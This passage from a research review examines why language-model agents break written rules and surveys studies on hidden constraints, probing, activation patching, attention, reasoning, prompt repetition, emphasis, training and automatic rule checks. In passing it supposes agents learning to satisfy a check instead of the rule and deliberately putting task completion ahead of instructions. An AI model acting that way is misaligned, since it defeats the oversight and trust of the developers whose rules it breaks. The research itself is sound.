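| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5% | 86.8% | 94.1% | 69.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 62.7% |

Seven models, including Llama-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did at least 12 percentage points worse on versions with the constraint removed than on versions where it was active. They tended to apply the constraint even when it no longer held. The two GPT-OSS models tended to make the opposite error, missing the constraint when it did hold. The other five, including Qwen3-14B, were roughly balanced.

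The split into two patterns may depend partly on the questions. *The Model Says Walk* also includes a newer set of 100 scenarios in which the active and removed versions differ by only a few words and human raters agreed on the answers. All ten models tested on this set applied the constraint when it was removed more often than they missed it when it was active. GPT-OSS-120B applied it in 24% of removed cases and missed it in 13% of active ones, which reverses its earlier pattern.

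### Looking for the constraint with a probe

Li, Krishnan and Padman used a linear probe to find out whether a model registers the constraint. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They adjusted the weights until the sum indicated whether the hidden state came from an active or a removed version, then tested the probe on scenarios it hadn't seen. They used the hidden state of the question's last token because the model computes the start of its answer from there.

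The probe was right 94.5% of the time at the best layer of Qwen3-14B and 88.0% at the best layer of GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models therefore appeared to have computed whether the constraint applied. But at those layers, the probe's output correlated only weakly with how strongly each model favoured the correct answer (0.125 and 0.224). The researchers take this as a sign that the models had the information but made little use of it.

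A probe can also succeed by picking up something else that differs between the texts. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests. The probe scored 0.881 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but predicting from prompt length alone scored 0.657. The study therefore removed, before training the probe, the part of each hidden state that prompt length could explain.

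The same problem could affect the car wash work. The 100 scenarios started from an earlier benchmark by the same group, in which active and removed versions differed in length by about ten words on average. If the four-version set has similar differences, the probe might partly have detected longer or more awkward text. It already reached 82% at layer 2 of GPT-OSS-20B, which is early for a model to have inferred that a car must be present. Testing on new scenarios prevents the probe from memorising individual questions, but not from learning style differences that many of them share.

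Probes can miss information too. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* used probes to predict which ingredients a fine-tuned model would avoid in a recipe. The best probe beat a simple baseline by 6.4 percentage points, but the model's own answer about what it would do beat that baseline by 10.4, so the model evidently had access to information that the probe couldn't detect.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

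Activation patching goes further than a probe because it changes the model's internal state and measures the effect on the answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman first ran the explicit version of a question and saved the last token's hidden state at the layer where the probe performed best. They then ran the active version and replaced its last token's hidden state at that layer with the saved one. If later layers use the saved state's information about the constraint, the model should now favour the correct answer more strongly.

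In Qwen3-14B, the average preference for the correct answer rose from 1.40 nats (odds of about 4 to 1) to 7.78 nats (about 2,400 to 1). Copying the same state into the removed version lowered the preference by only 0.84 nats. The copied state contains everything the model had computed by then, which may include the answer "drive", but a ready-made answer should have had a large effect on the removed version too.

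In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure changed the preference by −0.07 nats, which is close to zero. The researchers conclude that this model registers the constraint but doesn't use it, and they call the failure a routing problem rather than a knowledge problem.

"Repair" may be too strong for Qwen3-14B, since the model already favoured the correct answer before the patch. The result shows that the later layers can use information from the explicit version, but it does not show that the model's usual errors come from failing to use it.

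The failure in GPT-OSS-20B is also weak evidence. The researchers patched only one layer and note that patching several might work. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied single hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning, and on average only 17% of them recovered the answer in one model and 28% in another. A patch also can't be expected to move the answer further than the explicit version does at the same point. GPT-OSS-20B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so at the last token of the question it may not have settled on an answer in either version.

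The internal measurements cover only two models, and neither belongs to the group that over-applied constraints. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) also provides some evidence that information a probe can read does affect behaviour. In robot-control models, the better a probe could read the target of an instruction, the more likely the model was to carry the instruction out. This is a correlation, but it suggests that some systems may use more of the information they contain than others do.

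The main limitation for agents is that the active version of these questions leaves the constraint unstated. The model has to infer that the car must be at the car wash, whereas the changelog rule is written down. When Li, Krishnan and Padman stated the constraint, both models whose internals they examined answered about 94% of the questions correctly. The hidden-constraint experiments therefore test whether a model applies what it knows unprompted, and are only weak evidence about models ignoring written rules.

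To study the changelog rule in the same way, researchers would need a probe that detects whether the model interpreted the rule as putting new entries first or last. They could train it on many instructions that place things first or last, including unusual ones, and then apply it to runs in which the agent wrote at the top. If the probe indicated "first" while the model was processing the rule, the model probably misread it. If the probe indicated "last", the model interpreted the rule correctly but didn't apply it. This probe would need the same check for differences in style as the car wash probe.

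### Prompts that made models apply the constraint everywhere

Li, Krishnan and Padman tested whether asking a model to think about requirements first helps it use information it already has. They tried four prompts on ten models. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, break the goal into steps, or imagine that the most obvious resource was missing. On average, accuracy on the active versions rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points. On the removed versions it fell by 28 to 65 points, depending on the model and the prompt. The models mentioned the requirement in most of their responses and then acted on it whether or not it applied.

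Results from the newer human-checked scenarios largely contradict this finding, which would otherwise be a serious warning about any instruction to "check the rules carefully". *The Model Says Walk* used the same four types of prompt on four of the same models. The table shows, in percentage points, how much two of these prompt types increased the share of cases in which a model wrongly applied the constraint after it had been removed.

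| Model | Think step by step, original scenarios | Think step by step, human-checked scenarios | List the conditions, original scenarios | List the conditions, human-checked scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +40.4 | +1.3 | +35.1 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +56.9 | +1.3 | +53.4 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +46.8 | +0.3 | +44.7 | +4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +63.7 | −0.5 | +54.4 | −1.3 |

Breaking the goal into steps also made little difference on the human-checked scenarios. The only large increase in errors there, 31 points, came from asking DeepSeek-R1 to imagine that a resource was missing.

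Grading may account for some of the disagreement. In the original experiment, a single model judged free-form answers, while the newer one used a forced choice that a program could read. When Li, Zhang and colleagues gave a judge model the constraint from the active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to removed versions as wrong. If something similar happened in the original experiment whenever an answer mentioned the requirement, the prompts would look much more harmful than they were. It can't have happened to every answer, because most models scored well above 50% on the removed versions without the prompts.

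In the original experiment, turning on thinking mode also reportedly reduced accuracy on removed versions to 22% or less in four models, however many tokens they could use. One of the accuracies is −2%, which is impossible, so at least some of these figures are wrong. The human-checked results are more credible for now, and they suggest that the prompts have little effect either way. The probe and patching results don't depend on a judge, so this problem doesn't affect them.

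### Whether failed answers pay less attention to the constraint

People often suspect that a model breaks a rule because it didn't attend to it. Researchers can measure attention in a transformer and compare how much of it goes to a constraint when the model follows the constraint and when it breaks it.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, started with problems a model had already solved. They added features of its own correct answer, such as its length or method, as constraints, and the model had to solve each problem again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the maths problems but only 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. In one failure, it had to add up 40, 36 and 46 crabs while writing at least 18 sentences in a set style and avoiding the word "metal". It worked out all three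 numbers correctly but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

For seven models on maths problems, the researchers measured attention at each step of the answer. They took the smallest set of tokens that together received half of the attention, and compared the constraint's share of this set with its share of the whole text:

attention score = (share of constraint tokens in the high-attention set) / (share of constraint tokens in the text)

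If the constraint makes up 20% of the text but 30% of the high-attention set, the score is 1.5. The researchers averaged the scores over the last four layers. Failed answers had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end.

"Failed" here means that the model got the maths problem wrong, so the attention results don't directly show whether inattention causes missed rules. Models had little trouble with the constraints themselves. In a separate test with required keywords, they met more than 94% of the constraints on average while solving about 84% of the problems. The attention results suggest that a model can attend to a constraint at the expense of the task, but the direction of cause is uncertain, since a model that is already struggling might go back to the instructions more often.

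### Prohibitions that backfire

Rules such as "Do not use the word Paris" test this more directly, because the constraint is written down and a failure breaks it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word.

Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the word without the prohibition. This is a direct measure of habit, which most studies of agents lack. When the probability was below 20%, the model broke the rule in 5% of samples. When it was at least 80%, the model broke it in 44%. A fitted curve describes the trend, where P₀ is the probability without the rule and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

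P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

The failure rate is about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used (P₀ near 0) and about 45% for one it was nearly certain to use (P₀ near 1). Results for individual prompts varied widely around the curve, so the model's existing tendency to use a word explains only part of the failures.

Attention didn't explain the rest. Just before the model answered, its attention to the prohibition was almost the same whether it went on to obey or not. It attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, didn't include this comparison with successes.

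Without the prohibition, the forbidden word's probability rose in the same way for prompts that later succeeded and prompts that later failed. With the prohibition, the two groups separated only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In both groups, the feed-forward steps pushed towards the forbidden word and the attention steps eventually pushed against it, but in failures the feed-forward push was stronger and the attention push weaker.

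Rana then patched in the opposite direction, replacing the hidden state at the answer position with one from a run without the prohibition. Up to layer 17 this made no difference, because the later layers could still get information about the prohibition from its own tokens. In the last two layers, the patch raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 to 0.38 in successes, so it had removed much of the prohibition's effect. In failures, it lowered the probability by 0.11 to 0.14, which means the prohibition had been making the word more likely.

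Prohibiting a word can backfire. In some cases, naming the word seems to have primed the model to say it. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, but also in 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, the instruction clearly lowered the probability, but not enough to prevent the word. In the remaining third, it made little difference. Rana defined a failure as the model producing the word, which automatically accounts for part of the difference between failures and successes.

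The 40% are the clearest cases of a model registering a rule too weakly. The cases where naming the word backfired are harder to classify, because the model evidently responded to "Paris" but may not have combined it properly with "Do not". Failing to combine them would be close to shallow processing, but equal attention to the words can't show how well the model combined them.

Together, the two attention studies make it unlikely that a model breaks a rule in a short prompt just because it gives the rule too little attention. They don't show whether this also holds for an agent whose context file is followed by thousands of lines of code and tool output, where the rule is a much smaller share of the text. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, repeating the rule after a long history prevented most of the violations.

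## Ways tested to make models attend to a rule

If agents break unusual rules because they process them shallowly, changes similar to those that make people read more closely should help models too. Researchers have tested letting models reason for longer, restructuring the prompt, repeating or emphasising instructions, and training models to follow them. Developers can also add an automatic check outside the model. Few of these tests used unusual rules, and most used short prompts, so they are better evidence about following instructions in general than about following the changelog rule.

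### Reasoning before the answer

People miss fewer wrong words when they put accuracy ahead of speed. The nearest equivalent for a model is writing out its reasoning before answering. Li, Yu and colleagues (*When Thinking Fails*, 2025) tested this on two benchmarks. IFEval, the older test of ordinary instructions, has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, such as a minimum of 400 words. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another, so failing one can automatically fail others. Both benchmarks score a model by the share of constraints it satisfies.

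Asking models to reason step by step lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of 14 models and the ComplexBench scores of all of them. The table shows IFEval scores for five models, all now old, together with two attempted remedies. In one, the model reviewed its reasoning and answer and could revise them. In the other, a trained classifier decided for each prompt whether the model should reason.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Reasoning, then review | Reasoning only if the classifier recommends it |
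|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.6 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 | 68.8 |

Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in thinking mode also lowered its scores slightly, by 0.4 points on IFEval and 0.8 on ComplexBench. The IFEval drop was the same as when the prompt asked the model to reason.

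Li and colleagues examined cases in which reasoning changed the result and found four recurring patterns. Reasoning helped models produce a required format, such as valid JSON, and follow rules about particular words or letters, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on planning the content and missed a simple constraint, such as a word limit. It also hurt when a model added something that seemed helpful but broke a rule, such as English text in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

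Li and colleagues also measured a small Qwen model's attention to the constraints while it wrote its answer. Attention was usually lower after reasoning, and the drop was larger on average where reasoning had made the result worse. They think this may partly explain the failures. However, a model's total attention is fixed, and after reasoning it is also spread over the reasoning text, so average attention to the constraint could fall even if the model used the constraint just as well. The larger drop in cases where reasoning made the result worse is better evidence, but it is only a correlation, and Rana found almost no difference in attention between prohibitions that a model followed and those it broke.

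Neither remedy is a clear success. Reviewing the answer gave better results than reasoning alone for 11 of 14 models on IFEval, but worse results for 10 of 14 on ComplexBench. The classifier recovered much of the loss on IFEval, but for 10 of the 13 models with published scores it did slightly worse than answering directly every time. That comparison is approximate because the classifier was trained on half of the prompts and tested on the other half.

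*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (June 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by switching thinking mode on and off with the same models and prompts. It reports that thinking lowered the share of IFEval prompts that five Qwen3 models fully satisfied by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but the result changed, from pass to fail or the reverse, on 10% to 20% of prompts. Compliance rose by 5.3 points for constraints that need planning, such as reaching a total number of words, and fell by 8.5 points for constraints that need exactness, such as writing entirely in capitals or using no commas.

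The Qwen3 figures exaggerate how neat this division is, because the study grouped the constraints partly by whether thinking had helped with them. Four models from another family, Hunyuan, provide better evidence because the study didn't use their results to group the constraints. Thinking raised these models' compliance with planning constraints by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered their compliance with exactness constraints by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

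Much of the harm to exactness may come from longer answers rather than from inattention to the rule. Thinking made some answers longer, and a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2.

The changelog rule fits neither group well. Putting an entry at the bottom doesn't require an agent to count anything or control every character, so it's unclear from these results whether thinking would help.

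### Why more reasoning is not closer reading

A thinking model uses extra time to write new text, whereas a person can use it to reread the question. The new text may repeat the rule, leave it out or explain it away, as one model did with the infertile rabbits. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) found that during reasoning, attention went mostly to the model's own reasoning text rather than the prompt.

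Writing about a rule doesn't guarantee compliance either. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* used a small search model to score how relevant each piece of reasoning was to the constraint. For planning constraints, relevance barely predicted whether the answer complied (a correlation of about 0.02). The average score was higher where thinking had turned a success into a failure (2.82, from only 39 cases) than where it had turned a failure into a success (1.28). A passage that misstates the rule might also score as relevant. Still, if the models had failed because they ignored the rule, their scores should have been low.

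The same study copied parts of a successful run's internal state into a failed run while the model was still processing the prompt. For 52% of the sampled exactness failures with thinking on, at least one such copy fixed the answer. Some of these failures therefore depended on how the model processed the prompt in thinking mode, before it had written any reasoning. But in the failures that at least one copy fixed, 78% of the other copies also worked, regardless of which layer they came from. Perhaps these runs were so close to succeeding that almost any disturbance would have changed the outcome.

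### Making the model state the goal first

A question that requires a particular detail seems to work better on people than a general request to be careful. Two small studies tried something similar on models with the car wash question, which requires realising that the car must be at the car wash.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, February 2026) tested a prompt based on STAR, a method for preparing job interview answers. The model had to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, March 2026), put the same four steps inside the 60-line prompt of InterviewMate, a commercial interview coach.

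| Model | Prompt | Correct answers ("drive") |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No instructions | 0 of 20 |
| | Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| | Role, plus facts about the user and the parked car | 6 of 20 |
| | Role, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
| | Role, STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| | All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Role, plus STAR | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
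| | STAR inside the production prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| | STAR inside the production prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

Telling the model where the car was parked helped much less than making it write down the task. Jo found that in all 17 correct answers with role and STAR, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it had described it as getting the person there. Similarly, a wrong paraphrase of the changelog rule would go together with an entry at the top.

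Jo blames the collapse in the longer prompt on instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, one reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", then explained that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. This differs from the human case, because a person can reconsider before speaking, whereas a model that isn't in thinking mode has to continue from what it has already written. (The settings in the March trials switched thinking mode off.)

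This explanation doesn't fit most of the failures well. With the first user profile, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be there, so these weren't cases where the model answered too soon and then reasoned correctly. The production prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to answer in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps. All of these features changed at once, so their effects can't be separated.

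The samples are small, too. A score of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%, and 6 out of 20 with a rate from 12% to 54%. More seriously, both studies used a single question, to which "drive" was always the right answer. A prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would also have scored 100%. Li, Krishnan and Padman guarded against this by including cases where the constraint didn't apply. Their prompts made models apply it in those cases too, though this error largely disappeared on scenarios that people had checked.

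### Repeating the prompt

A language model processes each word using only the text before it, so if the answer options come before the question, it processes them without access to the question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, addressed this by sending the whole prompt twice. The model can then use the complete first copy when processing every word of the second, which makes this the closest equivalent to rereading.

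In experiments in early 2025 on seven models that didn't reason before answering, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly reduced it. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone should have produced only three or four such improvements. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the benefit came from the repeated text. The largest gain was on a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

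When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 combinations, hurt in one and made no clear difference in the rest. Leviathan and colleagues suggest that reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt anyway. The benefit may also depend on the model, since *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that repetition helped a GPT model without reasoning but not Claude Haiku. An earlier study that Leviathan and colleagues cite found no gains from repeating only the question.

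These experiments measured correct answers, not compliance with rules, but they suggest a test for agents. A context file usually comes before the developer's request, so the model processes a rule like "New changelog entries go at the bottom" before the task that requires editing the changelog. Repeating the file after the request would let the model process the rule again after processing the task. If this improved compliance more than repeating the file before the request, the order would matter, not just the number of repetitions.

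### Restating the rule before acting

Restatement repeats only the rule. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* compared restating the rule in a reminder added to the prompt with restating it at the start of the model's reasoning. For a prompt that asked for an itinerary without commas, the second method began the reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

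*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* reports that restating the rule at the start of a model's reasoning raised accuracy on IFEval by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points in four models. The model that gained most, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, scored 1.9 points higher with this method than with a reminder in the prompt. Putting the rule just before the point where the model continues writing therefore seems to help a little more than repeating it in the prompt.

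A language model separate from those being tested wrote these restatements from the original instructions, and the researchers inserted them. For an agent that had misread the changelog rule, this would supply the right reading. If the agent had to restate the rule itself, it might write "new entries go at the top" and then follow its own mistake. Comparing the two would help test shallow processing, which predicts that a correct restatement supplied from outside should help much more than one the agent writes. The agent's own version would also show whether it had misread the rule.

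Having a model copy out its instructions at length is probably not a good way to make it attend to them. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of a long prompt DeepSeek-V3.2 copied word for word into its reasoning on maths problems. Accuracy was between 55% and 64% when the overlap was below 40%. With more copying, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, and the reasoning became almost three times as long. The pattern held among problems that needed the same number of steps, but a model might also copy more because it is already struggling with the problem.

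### Capitals, reminders and pressure

Capitals help people notice more errors, partly by making them more suspicious of everything. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in 13 models by putting the part of a text that contained the answer in capitals and the rest in lower case. Every text-only model that answered without reasoning first paid more attention to the capitalised words. Reasoning weakened this effect. Accuracy rose in some conditions and fell in others.

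Capitals may also affect models differently from people, because a reader sees the same word in larger letters, while a model may receive "BOTTOM" as different tokens from "bottom". Dillitzer and colleagues emphasised answers in reading and knowledge tests, not rules, and didn't measure false alarms. So far there is good evidence that capitals attract a model's attention, but little evidence that they make it follow an unusual rule.

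*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) reports what looks like stronger evidence that emphasis helps. Mittal gave three models a formatting rule together with another task, such as a maths problem. With only the original request, the models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. Adding tasks reduced this to as little as 67%. Compliance was 90% to 100% when the rule appeared under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and the prompt ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions.

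However, the emphasised version was also an easier task. It kept the formatting rule but dropped the original writing task, such as an essay, so the models had less to write. With one trivia question added, answers averaged 248 tokens, compared with 558 without the emphasis. This could explain why compliance was often higher than with the original request alone.

A second experiment by Mittal isolates the effect of the closing reminder better, because it compared the same prompts, each containing one to five rules, with and without it. The reminder raised the share of answers that followed every rule by an average of only 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Individual results ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, though each was based on few prompts.

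Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was also 6 to 10 points lower with a formatting rule and the reminder than with no rule. Mittal also reports that o4-mini's maths accuracy fell from 93% to 27%, but the first figure is for one problem without a rule and the second is for three problems with a rule. With five problems and a rule, accuracy was 54%, so something other than the rule must have affected the result.

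Models can't be paid as participants in psychology experiments are, but a prompt can say that an instruction comes from an authority or matters to someone. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) tested such statements on five models, using instructions that the models followed only 3.8% of the time by default. A prefix that invoked authority raised this to 55.1%, emotional appeals raised it to 44.6%, and meaningless filler text raised it to 26.3%. Nearly half of the apparent effect of authority could therefore come from making the instruction longer and more conspicuous. These prefixes only loosely resemble paying people, because money mainly seemed to make people more cautious about answering.

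### Training models to obey system messages

People who often take paid surveys pass more attention checks, perhaps because they have learned that a page can contain hidden instructions. Training could teach a model something similar. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (May 2026) describes how the company trained two coding models to follow rules in the system message, such as restrictions on tools or output format.

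Poolside found that following system-message rules needed separate attention. Without it, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, tended to make models forget these rules. Over half of the agentic tasks then earned no reward because the model had broken a rule before its code was evaluated.

Poolside used a language model to invent behavioural requirements that suited each coding task, and added them to the system message. It then collected examples in which a model completed the task and met the requirements, and trained its own models on them. To track progress, a judge model split each system message into separate requirements and scored the model's work against each. Poolside reports that experiments with the training data improved both rule-following and performance on the coding tasks, but gives no figures for how often the final models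 followed the rules.

Unlike human experience with surveys, training can do more than teach a model to look for rules. It can also weaken the habits that compete with them or make finishing the task less of a priority, so an improvement would fit most explanations of the original failures. Requirements that a model invents to suit a task may also be fairly conventional. A model trained on them might get better at following typical rules but still break an unusual one by putting the changelog entry at the top. Testing it on matched pairs of usual and unusual rules would show whether training had narrowed the gap between them.

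### Checks outside the model

A developer can also check for violations with software instead of relying on how well the agent reads the rules. For the changelog, a short script could compare the entries' dates and reject any change in which the newest isn't last. *ContextCov* (March 2026) generates such checks automatically. It uses ordinary software to split a context file into individual rules, then language models to clarify each rule and write a program that checks it. For rules that call for judgement, the models instead write guidelines that a language model uses to review the agent's changes. Some programs block forbidden commands before they run. Others inspect the code or the project's structure and report violations for the agent to correct.

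Sharma evaluated the system on 300 programming tasks from 12 repositories, using an agent running on GPT-5.2. Because the tasks predate context files, a language model wrote the files from each project's existing documentation and settings. The table compares the agent alone, the agent with review comments from a second model, and the agent with automatic checks. Both kinds of feedback could continue for up to five rounds.

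| Feedback to the agent | Final changes with no detected violation | Programming tasks solved | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| Comments from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| Automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

With the checks, no violations of rules about commands or project structure remained, and the agent solved more tasks. But the increase in compliance is partly due to the scoring, because the same checks were used to give the agent feedback and to score its compliance. If a check was wrong, the agent could learn to satisfy the check instead of the rule.

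The 50.3% for comments from a second model also needs some caution. The paper reports the same count, 151 of 300, and the same average number of violations for the changes that passed the automatic checks and for those that satisfied the second model. These are different measurements, so one set of figures may be a mistaken copy of the other.

Some checks apply rules where they don't belong. Sharma had people examine 384 violations that the checks had detected in existing code, and they judged 82.8% to be genuine, so about one in six was a false alarm. The system also deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, "Use pnpm", which names one tool for installing software, makes it block three alternatives throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma argues that developers can correct an excessive block but may not notice a missed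 violation. That is reasonable for a preference about tools, but a wrongly blocked command could stop urgent work.

A check works almost regardless of why the agent broke the rule. If the agent never opened the context file, it learns the rule from the error message. If it misread "bottom" as "top", the message corrects the misreading, and if it acted from habit or forgot the rule, the message arrives while it can still fix the entry. An agent that deliberately put finishing the task first must still comply if the check blocks everything else. The rise from 67.0% to 88.3% is therefore very weak evidence about which of these causes was responsible. At most, a successful correction shows that the agent was able to do what the rule required.

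The closest human parallel is the survey in which participants had to repeat an attention check until they passed. This also changed how they approached later tasks. But an agent that starts a new session with the same context file does not remember the correction, so it may repeat the mistake and need the check again.

Shallow processing could still cause an error when a language model writes the program that checks the rule. If the model reads "bottom" as "top", the program will reject every correct entry. But a person can inspect the program before using it, and needs to do so only once for each rule. The program would also be useful evidence of how the model interpreted the rule, separate from any habit that affects an agent while it edits the file.
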